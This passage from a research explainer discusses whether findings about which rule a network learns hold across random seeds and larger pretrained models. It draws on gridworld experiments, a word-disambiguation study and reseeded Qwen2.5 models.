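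Even if small agents prefer the exclusive-or to a longer rule, a large pretrained model may not, which is a strong reason not to generalize from any one comparison. The method transfers better, as long as the experimenter measures length, salience and solo learning time using the pretrained model itself.

Scale doesn't necessarily remove the influence of the seed either. In the question experiment, each deeper model applied a single rule more consistently than the shallow models did, but the deeper models still differed in which rule they applied. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that repeating their experiment on frontier models would be infeasible, and that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour might not hold after retraining with another seed.

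Researchers can test how far a finding extends by repeating the analysis on larger models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines how language models learn to resolve ambiguous words. Across seeds of a 14-million-parameter model, the skill developed in much the same way, but the layer containing the important components varied. The researchers then repeated their analysis on a 410-million-parameter model. An equivalent gridworld test would check whether the preferred rule stays the same in larger networks, even if its location inside them changes.

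Zhao and colleagues found a way to produce many versions of a larger model with less compute. They took pretrained Qwen2.5 language models, randomised the final attention layer and the output layer, and continued training with 80 different seeds. On one mixture of data, the versions with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group that learned to answer in a multiple-choice format and a group that did not. The versions with 1.5 billion parameters consistently learned it.

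An experimenter could do the same with a pretrained vision model and the glyph rooms. However, all the versions would share most of their pretrained weights, just as runs from a single walking agent would. Forty-seven versions could show which rule that one model tends to learn, but a claim about pretrained models in general would need several separately pretrained models.
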